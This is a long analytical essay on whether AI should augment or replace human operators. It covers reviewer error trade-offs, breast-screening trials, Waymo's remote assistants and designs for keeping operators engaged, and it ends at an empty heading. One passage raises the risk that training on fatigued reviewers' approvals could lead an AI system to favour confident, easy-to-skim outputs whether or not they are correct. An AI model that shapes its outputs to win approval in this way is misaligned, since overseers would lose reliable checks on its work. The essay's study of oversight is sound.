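If working with AI weakens an operator's ability to find errors, an organization can either give the operator more of the work, so they can still check the machine, or stop relying on the operator to check it. The better choice depends on how many of the machine's errors the operator corrects, how many of its sound decisions they wrongly override, and what else would catch an error.

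### Four arrangements

Augmentation and replacement cover at least four arrangements. An easy way to tell most of them apart is to ask what would happen if the person did nothing for an hour:

| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing for an hour | At a distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted work | Makes each decision with the AI's help | Nobody makes the decisions | The operator chooses valve settings, using the AI's forecast of the level |
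| Approval | Accepts or rejects the AI's decisions | The AI's decisions wait | The operator accepts or changes each setting the AI proposes |
| Fallback | Takes over when the AI asks, or on noticing a problem | The AI carries on | The AI moves the valves, and the operator can stop it |
| Unattended operation | None while the process runs | The AI carries on | The AI moves the valves, and an automatic shutdown deals with trouble |

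The table concerns only the final decision. The AI may also take over earlier stages of the task, such as analysing the readings.

When operators approve an AI's settings, the AI may be assisting them or replacing them, depending on how they review its work. The operators who reviewed the AI's settings at Yokkaichi were still performing the task as long as they judged each setting for themselves. If operators accept every setting without judging it, the AI is performing the task and they are only supervising it.

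An operator's job can change from making decisions to approving them, and then to serving as a fallback, while the job description still says that the AI assists the operator. Suppose an operator chooses valve settings with suggestions from an AI, and the company changes the screen so that the suggested setting is already filled in. At first the operator works out a setting and compares it with the suggestion. After some months without problems, they press "accept" without working out their own setting, and the job has become approval. If the company then lets the software apply any suggestion the operator hasn't answered within two minutes, the operator has become a fallback.

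The acceptance rate will not show this change, because a skilled operator would also accept nearly all of a good AI's suggestions. It is more informative to find out which readings the operator checked before accepting, and what setting they would have chosen themselves.

Definitions based on responsibility can miss the change too. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly by orthopaedic surgeons, defines augmentation as AI giving recommendations while clinicians "retain full responsibility for interpretation and action". A clinician who approves a recommendation without looking at the evidence is still fully responsible for it.

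Oettl and colleagues also argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once a machine has fully automated a task. The evidence on AI assistance gives reason to worry before then. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still moved the camera and decided what to remove, and their unaided detection fell, although lost skill may not be the reason. The software engineers who learned a new library with an AI assistant did worse on the quiz. Oettl and colleagues see a greater threat in trainees who use AI so early that they never acquire basic skills, which could happen long before full automation.

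### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer can change its output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer corrects a share c of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The joint error rate, which is the share of final outputs that are wrong, is then:

joint error rate = 0.05(1 − c) + 0.95f

The errors that the reviewer leaves in place make up 0.05(1 − c), and those that the reviewer adds make up 0.95f. For 1,000 outputs:

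| | c | f | AI errors left | Errors added | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Skilled reviewer | 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 4.4% |
| Reviewer who has lost skill | 30% | 2% | 35 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Reviewer who has become reluctant | 30% | about 0.5% | 35 | about 5 | about 4.0% |

The reviewer who has lost skill corrects 15 errors in every 1,000 outputs but adds 19, so the organization would do better to use the AI alone. A manager who counts only corrections would mistakenly think the reviewer useful.

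The reluctant reviewer gets the best result in the table despite correcting no more errors. The reluctant and skilled reviewers have the same sensitivity (d′), about 2.05, compared with about 1.53 for the reviewer who has lost skill.

If e is the AI's error rate, a reviewer improves on the AI only when:

c > f × (1 − e) / e

Improving an AI can make a helpful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer's skill doesn't decline. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 2% of its correct outputs must correct more than 38% of its errors to improve on the AI alone. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer would have to correct more than 198% of its errors, which is impossible. A reviewer who corrects half of the new version's errors helps only if they override fewer than about 0.5% of its correct outputs.

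The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. The reviewer who has lost skill corrects 15 errors and adds 19, so they reduce harm overall if an uncorrected error is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong override. At Yokkaichi, for example, wrongly returning the column to conventional control would waste some steam, while leaving a dangerous setting in place could do much more damage. An objection adds no error if it leads to a second look that confirms the AI's answer, though the second look takes time.

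*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to recall the woman for tests. The researchers took past mammograms from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, and had pairs of experienced readers arbitrate. They counted cancers that doctors had found at that screening, at the next one three years later, or in between.

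Arbitration removed about 3,900 of roughly 5,300 false recalls. It also dropped about 117 of the 473 cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged, including 93 that the AI had flagged. It therefore avoided about 33 false recalls for each cancer it dropped. Arbitration greatly reduces the number of mistakes, but whether it reduces harm depends on how bad a delayed diagnosis is compared with a needless recall.

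After arbitration, the final result with AI was about as good as with two human readers. Reading with AI found 49.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of the healthy women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. But most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers that appeared between screenings was lost during arbitration. Beforehand, the AI and the first reader between them had flagged 32.4% of these cancers, while two human readers had flagged 15.4%. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

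Calling all 93 decisions poor judgement would be unfair. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. The original screening had also missed 80 of the 93 cancers, and some may have been too faint for anyone to confirm.

Simulations can overlook this human effect. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a simulation with Google's AI as second reader increased cancer detection by 17.7%. When people arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, which used the same version of the AI, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

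### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

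When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they made its results worse. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, the people judging hotel reviews must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and those classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are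 also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, operators who lose skill would give worse answers of their own and also be worse at deciding when to use them instead of the AI's.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with newer studies, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). More capable AI has not removed this shortfall, at least in the tasks that researchers have studied.

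Human-AI teams can outperform both people and AI working alone, as they did in the bird task and in a review that Oettl and colleagues cite, but the two larger analyses indicate that this is not typical.

These averages are of little use for predicting results in any particular control room, because the experiments covered many kinds of task and their results varied widely. In the 2026 analysis, the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also note that the results do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time. If reviewers lose skill, an hour-long experiment would overstate how well the combination will perform after several years.

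Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having a person review everything. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. These combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with significantly better results, although the comparison was exploratory and the studies may have differed in other ways.

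### Replacing some of the readers in Sweden

The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with screening in which an AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore replaced the second reader for most women and assisted the remaining reader.

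Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if none was due:

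| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers matter most for the safety of replacing a reader because they include the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper end of that interval, an 18% increase, was below the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the lower rate could be due to chance.

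This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because it comes from real screening with random assignment and covers errors that nobody caught at the time. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked them, so the trial does not show which change produced the benefit. It also does not show that the radiologists were unnecessary, since at least one read every mammogram. Gommers made the same point in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, which adds that the trial used one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. These radiologists had learned to read mammograms before the AI arrived. Radiologists who train in a programme with 44% fewer readings will get less practice, unless the programme also employs fewer of them.

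Replacing a reader can also create new work for the others. In Warren and colleagues' study, ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by about 40%. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader in routine screening.

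### The case for replacement

One reason to remove the operator is that a weak human check can lead designers to neglect better safeguards, as Uber did when it relied on the operator in its test car to handle emergencies. A designer who knows nobody will be watching has to handle those emergencies another way. But replacing the operator is safer only if the designer does so and somebody has measured how the machine performs alone. Removing even a poor reviewer lets through the errors they would have caught, and may take away the organization's only sign that the machine makes errors.

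A machine also performs more consistently than a person, because it does not tire or lose attention after months without trouble, but only while it receives the kind of data its developers tested it on. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, combined results from tests of AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, the AI rated the one with cancer as more suspicious about 89% of the time on average, but in a new screening programme the figure could plausibly be from 73% to 96%. When researchers ran Google's AI on current mammograms at 12 NHS sites, without using its results for patients, the data had changed enough that they had to adjust its threshold for recalling a woman. A system needs someone to watch for such changes even if nobody checks its individual decisions.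 The review concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

Replacement is also easier to justify when the machine can stop safely. The operators at Yokkaichi can return the column to conventional control, and an automatic system could be designed to do the same. Google's mammography AI has a simple version of this. It did not assess 8.7% of the women in Warren and colleagues' sample, including those with breast implants or an unusual number of images, and two people would still have to read those mammograms. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so when the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the pilots had to take over at once.

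A safe stop protects only against problems that the machine recognises, so a drifting sensor that the AI trusts would not trigger it.

### The case for augmentation

An operator adds most when they have evidence the machine lacks or judge the same evidence independently. In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed if they worked alone and 39% if they could see its output. At those rates, if an AI missed 10% of all cancers, the AI and a reader together would miss 2.9% when the reader worked alone and 6.1% when the reader saw the AI's output.

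Independent evidence can also mislead. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. They had earlier mammograms for comparison in about three-quarters of these cases, and said that these mammograms had influenced about two-thirds of those decisions.

People are also useful in situations the machine was not built for, such as reading the mammograms that Google's AI excludes, which are routine for human readers. This argument is weaker when the situation is also new to the person, or when they must respond within seconds. The pilots of Flight 447 took over in conditions they had not been trained for. Leaving the hardest cases to people works best if they still handle enough such cases to be good at them, though giving them that practice has drawbacks.

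Another argument for augmentation is that someone should be accountable for harmful decisions. But making operators accountable does not make them better at catching errors. An operator without a meaningful role can be blamed for errors but does not guard against them. Accountability also does not require an operator, since the organization can accept responsibility for the machine.

### The people behind driverless taxis

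Driverless taxis show which human tasks remain after a machine takes over the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the company's fleet in October 2026 at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research group, found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (Domonoske, 2026, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). The comparison included people driving very badly, so the advantage over careful drivers is presumably smaller. The figure also covers Waymo's whole operation, including its remote staff, so it does not show how safe the software would be without them.

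In February 2026, Waymo (2026) said that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The vehicles were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride. (The fleet has since grown, and Waymo may have hired more agents.)

The agents advise the software but do not steer. About half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing, and that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Other workers park, charge, repair and clean the cars at depots, as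 Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* describes.

The tasks left to people are therefore mostly giving advice in unusual situations, dealing with other people, and doing physical work. Agents do not continuously check the driving. One agent cannot watch 43 cars, so the agents can help only when a vehicle or someone else alerts them to a problem. If the software misjudges the road and does not recognise that anything is wrong, it has to avoid the crash by itself. Unlike the operator in Tempe, the agents are not supposed to prevent a collision at the last second, so the car's safety does not depend on their constant attention.

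But stopping or waiting for advice can cause harm. A car that stops in the wrong place can block traffic or an ambulance. Domonoske describes a Waymo she had called in Los Angeles that caused trouble for construction workers trying to get a large truck through an intersection.

Remote staff can also make mistakes, and the software then has to catch them. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with autonomous vehicles about their remote staff. According to Markey's office (2026), every company claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. The companies also differed in how much delay they allowed between the vehicle and the person advising it. The office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. Markey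 is preparing legislation on remote assistance, so he is not a neutral source, but the reasoning is sound because a driver in the car could reject bad advice that the software accepts.

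## Ways to keep operators active in the task

A driver can reject bad advice only while keeping track of what the car is doing, and people who mostly watch a machine tend to lose track. Designers can try to prevent this by leaving certain decisions to the operator, handing a task back occasionally, asking for the operator's judgement before showing the machine's answer, or showing more of what the machine is doing. All of these measures take time or attention, and few experiments have tested whether they help operators catch the machine's errors.

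### Leaving the decision with the operator

A machine can collect and analyse information while the operator still chooses what to do. Making that choice keeps the operator looking at the readings and predicting what should happen next.

*Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review for the NRC, describes a 2001 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that supports this arrangement. Students ran a simulated environmental control system with a program that helped them deal with faults. One version guided the students in finding the fault themselves. Another diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and the most automated version also carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In 10% of trials the program gave no help. Students used to the first version coped better in these trials, partly because they had been looking at different information. They presumably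 noticed at once that the help had stopped, so this is better evidence about diagnosis than about noticing errors.

An operator can also keep only the final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots flew a simulated aircraft along a path, watched lights and gauges for abnormal readings, and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer identified each target and fired at it. In another, the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots who made this decision responded to abnormal readings in an average of 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.81 seconds when targeting was fully automatic, but they followed the flight path less accurately.

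Catching the computer's mistakes is a different task from responding quickly to a gauge. Each automated run included one mistake, a wrong weapon, and with full automation the pilots reported all but one of these. They knew they would have to state afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, which probably kept them watching. Asking operators to report on a machine's performance may therefore be a simple way to keep their attention on it. But the runs lasted only six minutes, so the experiment does not show whether this would work over a whole shift.

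Designers can also build stopping points into processes that can be paused. When O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale Power, a designer of small nuclear reactors, in 2016, the company planned to divide reactor startup into automatic sequences, each ending at a checkpoint where operators would verify the result before starting the next one. Checkpoints give operators a reason to look at particular times, so they are not expected to watch throughout. But an operator can press "continue" without checking, and O'Hara and Higgins report no test of how many errors operators would catch at the checkpoints.

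### Handing the task back

Adaptive allocation changes who performs a task while the work is under way. The change can happen on a schedule or in response to, for example, the operator's request, poor performance or a heavy workload.

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short return to manual work improves later monitoring. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants did much the same flying tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, while an automated routine monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been missing too many of the routine's failures took over. In the comparison groups, the monitoring stayed automated throughout.

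All groups caught few of the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If this is a relative gain, someone who had caught 30% of the failures would then catch about 50%.

This is good evidence for a short-term benefit, but O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test. The sessions ended 40 minutes after the participants gave the task back, so the gain may not last for a whole shift. Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or it may have broken their habit of ignoring that part of the screen. The participants took back a monitoring task, whereas an operator who takes back two valves also has to control them. That should exercise more of the relevant skills, but the experiment did not test it.

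Experience with different amounts of automation may also help operators understand the machine. In a 2003 study by Ryser that O'Hara and Higgins describe, trainee operators ran a simulated methanol plant. Some trained mainly with manual control, others with a lot of automation, and a third group with varying amounts. The third group understood the automation's role best.

Most of the adaptive systems in the review were instead designed to give people more help when they were busy. They generally improved performance, but some experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so the benefit in those cases may have come from having automation at all. Most participants were students using simplified simulations.

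Handovers also create problems. In an experiment with Tetris, switching in either direction between manual play and automatic help disrupted the players' thinking. In another experiment, with simulated ground vehicles, switching hurt performance when people were already busy. An operator can also forget whether the automation is in control, as the Asiana pilots did with the autothrottle.

Letting operators decide when to hand over a task or take it back avoids surprises. Kidwell and colleagues found that people who requested changes themselves performed better and felt more confident than people whose automation changed with their performance, although they also had more work. But an operator who has stopped paying attention to a reliable machine has little reason to ask for the task back. Scheduled handovers therefore seem better for maintaining error detection, provided the operator can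 postpone them when something else needs attention.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's has an expectation that did not come from the AI. One reason to want this is that, in the breast-screening experiment described earlier, when readers could not see the AI's output, they found far more of the cancers it had missed.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, called cognitive forcing functions, push people to think before they accept an answer. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with them than with designs that simply showed the suggestion and an explanation.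 But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy demanding thought, so they may not work as well for the operators who most need them.

A later experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, suggests that asking people to be careful is not enough. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles and accepted or rejected automated advice. When their trust in the advice was inappropriate, some received a message to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not improve their decisions about when to follow the advice. Similarly, many people in the life-support experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Operators can read a warning without changing what they do, whereas entering a valve setting requires them to at least choose a number.

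An operator may still enter the number without thinking, for example by using the same setting every time or copying the last one. A supervisor could look for such patterns, but an operator who wants to avoid the work will probably find a way.

Even honest estimates take time. If an operator needs three minutes to work out a setting, working out all 32 settings in a shift would take 96 minutes, or a fifth of the shift. The operator would also disagree with the AI many times when the AI is right, especially if the AI is better at the task. The operator should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to check again rather than to override the AI.

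Judging first also does not help if both answers depend on the same bad information, such as the readings of a drifting level sensor.

### Showing what the machine is doing

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation whose workings people can see from automation so unobtrusive that people see through it without noticing it. Operators need the first kind to catch errors. The paper cites emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing deliberately designed MCAS to be transparent in the second sense.

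Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency in three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation, such as controllers and interlocks, that controls or protects individual parts of the plant. These displays appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third experiment, separate displays showed the activity of automation that carried out whole procedures, and the benefit did not appear.

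This evidence is especially useful because the participants were professionals in a realistic control room. The difference may arise because operators already know what a valve controller is supposed to do, so they can easily interpret its state. A display about an automated procedure gives them something new to read and requires them to follow a longer chain of actions. The AI at Yokkaichi has features of both, because it controls two familiar valves but chooses their settings in ways that operators may not recognise.

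Much of the research on AI systems uses a model by Chen and colleagues, in which the first level of a display shows a system's goals, the second its reasons, and the third its expected results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of this model and found that performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and that the evidence for improved situation awareness was weak. The tests are also hard to combine because researchers displayed different information for the same level.

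Other reviews and experiments are more favourable:

- *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, found a generally beneficial effect, with some variation between studies.
- *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on automatic collision avoidance at sea, tested displays of the system's reasoning on 34 navigators. The displays affected situation awareness and performance, apparently for the better, without changing mental workload.
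- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, more transparent advice led to more accurate and faster decisions, although the message to check carefully had no effect.
- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also found that transparency made people more accurate. Letting people choose how much information to see did not help more than a fixed setting.

Transparency therefore has broader experimental support than the other measures, particularly for people deciding whether to accept advice. There is less evidence that it helps professionals notice an error nobody has asked them to judge. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes planned simulator experiments on this problem at Halden in Norway. They are meant to test ways of helping operators cope when automation hides a process fault or automatic systems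 work against each other. The presentation gives no results.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues note that people rarely examine explanations in detail and that explanations can themselves be wrong. They cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

Operators can check an AI's conclusion better when the display shows evidence that could contradict it, not just the AI's reasons. In the earlier example of the drifting level sensor, a message might say that the AI reduced the outflow because the level was falling. That would accurately describe the AI's reasoning but repeat the sensor's error. Showing the flows in and out would give the operator a chance to notice the problem.

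Displaying an AI's confidence in its outputs can help operators decide which ones to check. Suppose an AI marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 7 of its 10 errors. An operator who checks only the marked outputs, and catches 80% of the errors among them, would find 5 or 6 errors with a tenth of the work. Checking all 1,000 equally well would find 8. However, operators may stop checking the other 900 outputs, which contain the three errors the AI did not mark. An AI that relies on a drifting sensor would probably also fail to mark the resulting errors as uncertain.

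### Proposals for supervising AI agents

To counter approval fatigue and similar problems with AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of measures for the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. They tested none of the measures themselves, but some have support from other research:

| Proposal | What it should do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first, or choose when to see the AI's | Keep the AI's answer from shaping theirs | Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance, but did not study agents |
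| The system asks reviewers what their approval assumes, or what would change their mind | Make them think at important moments | Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect on error detection, and a simpler message to check carefully did not help in another experiment |
| Agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions for review | Reduce fatigue from constant approvals | Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect |
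| People alternate between working with and without AI | Prevent fatigue and keep them engaged | The 1996 flight-simulator experiment supports a related measure |
| Organizations track review times, disagreements and requests for evidence | Reveal when reviewers stop checking | Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect, and tracking requests for evidence is their own new idea |
| Reviewers do not benefit from approving the output, and have no targets that reward speed | Remove reasons to approve carelessly | Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument, not a test |

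They also recommend breaks, shared shifts, training and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

Grouping an agent's actions for review, such as 20 related changes to a computer program, lets the operator see how they fit together and respond once instead of 20 times. But the operator sees them only after the agent has finished. That is acceptable if the operator can undo the work, but not if the agent has already sent a payment. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that agents stop for explicit verification before consequential actions, which would cover this case if designers can identify those actions in advance.

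Tracking reviewers has drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the screen open for an extra minute. A drop in disagreements with the AI could mean either that the reviewer has stopped checking or that the AI has improved.

Careless approvals may affect future versions of the AI, because developers often train systems on people's responses and may count an approval as a success. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could favour such outputs whether or not they are correct. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing whether an agent's style changes in this way as its reviewer tires. The risk is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

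They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, often while it is still working. This distinction is fair, but people may still learn which actions deserve attention, and an organization that adds too many checks could make that harder.

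### A new role for the column operator

Suppose an AI moves the valves at a column like the one at Yokkaichi, and the plant wants its operators to catch the AI's errors. The engineers could begin by listing errors the AI might make, rather than the tasks that automation leaves to operators. For each error, they would ask what evidence could expose it, what would make the operator look at that evidence, and how much time the operator would have.

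Ecological interface design can help show operators the evidence. As O'Hara and Higgins describe it, designers first analyse how the plant works to find what information operators need, then show it graphically, from individual components up to the plant's main functions. For a distillation column, that would mean showing the level next to a comparison of the flows in and out.

The engineers might make these changes:

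| Change | Detection step it supports | Cost or hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The screen compares the flows in and out, using meters that do not depend on the level sensor | Getting independent evidence to the operator | Flow meters can be wrong too, so some mismatches are false alarms |
| At four unpredictable times per shift, the operator enters the setting they would choose and the level they expect in 15 minutes, before seeing the AI's setting | Looking at the evidence and comparing it with an expectation | About 12 minutes per shift, and operators may enter a routine number |
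| The operator runs the column by hand for half an hour per shift, during a quiet period | Looking at the evidence and comparing it with an expectation | More steam, and a risk of mistakes at each handover |
| The screen shows the AI's forecasts of the level next to what actually happened | Judging whether a mismatch means an error | The forecasts can look right if they use the same faulty sensor |
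| A large disagreement leads to a second check, and the operator may return the column to conventional control without asking anyone | Judging the mismatch and acting in time | Unnecessary checks and some lost steam savings |

Handovers need particular care. The screen should show prominently whether the operator or the AI controls the valves, and the AI should not take them back until the operator hands them over. The alarms and interlocks would stay on throughout.

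The estimates and the manual control would take 42 minutes, or about 9% of an eight-hour shift. If the AI saves 40% of steam, as it did at Yokkaichi, and steam use changes as soon as control does, half an hour of manual control per shift would raise steam use by about 4% compared with AI control throughout. The plant would still use 37.5% less steam than with manual control alone.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of error. A sensor that drifts throughout a shift would affect all four estimates. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing the problem, the operator would notice it about 94% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because an operator who explains away a mismatch once may do so again. But if the AI chooses a single bad setting and corrects it 15 minutes later, the operator has only a one in eight chance of making an estimate during that time.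 The plant would need automatic protection against any brief error that could do serious damage.

The engineers should also automate the comparison of flows and have an alarm sound when liquid seems to be accumulating unnoticed, because the operator cannot check all the time. But an alarm covers only problems that someone anticipated. The operator's estimates and manual control are mainly useful for problems that nobody anticipated, so managers should not judge the new role only by how well the operator catches a drifting sensor.

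## How much skill to keep in reserve, and how to maintain it

In the column example, operators spend 42 minutes of each shift on estimates and manual control. That could be more practice than they need or far too little. To find out, the plant would have to decide how many errors its operators must catch without automated help, and for how long. Gan and Gan model this decision for an organization whose staff check work with an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

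### Why a better checker can leave people with less skill

Suppose a company uses AI to maintain an important piece of software, and reviewers use an automated analysis tool to look for errors in the changes. In the model, reviewers have three sources of evidence: simple checks that anyone could make, their own specialised skill, and the tool. If the sources are independent, their contributions add up when measured in units of d′ squared (d′ being how well a reviewer separates wrong changes from sound ones):

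d′² = basic evidence + skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the basic evidence at 0.25. A reviewer with a skill of 2.46 and no working checker therefore has a d′² of 2.71 and a d′ of about 1.65. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this reviewer would detect half of all errors. How much one more unit of skill would help depends on the checker:

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Errors detected with a skill of 2.46 | With a skill of 3.46 | Gain |
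|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not working) | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 points |
| 2.25 (least informative) | 72.0% | 78.7% | 6.7 points |
| 16 (most informative) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

Reviewers with the most informative checker catch nearly every error, so more skill hardly helps while the checker works. More skill would help a lot during an outage, but the checker works most of the time. An organization that weighs the cost of training against the errors it prevents will therefore train less after it buys a better checker.

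Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in their checkers. Each decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much extra training to pay for, and tries to minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. After a long period without problems, the checker stops working:

| | Least informative checker | Intermediate checker | Most informative checker |
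|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept as practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the outage starts | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

People with no specialized training would detect about 12.6% of errors, so the organization with the best checker starts the outage with reviewers who are not much better than novices. It begins rebuilding their skill immediately, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

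Buying the best checker still makes sense if the aim is to miss as few errors as possible. Over a long history that includes outages, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. But during outages alone, the organization with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

Nobody in these three organizations is careless or underestimates the loss of skill. The reserve shrinks further if the organization bears only part of the harm from its mistakes. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% if it bore all of it.

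### What the model assumes

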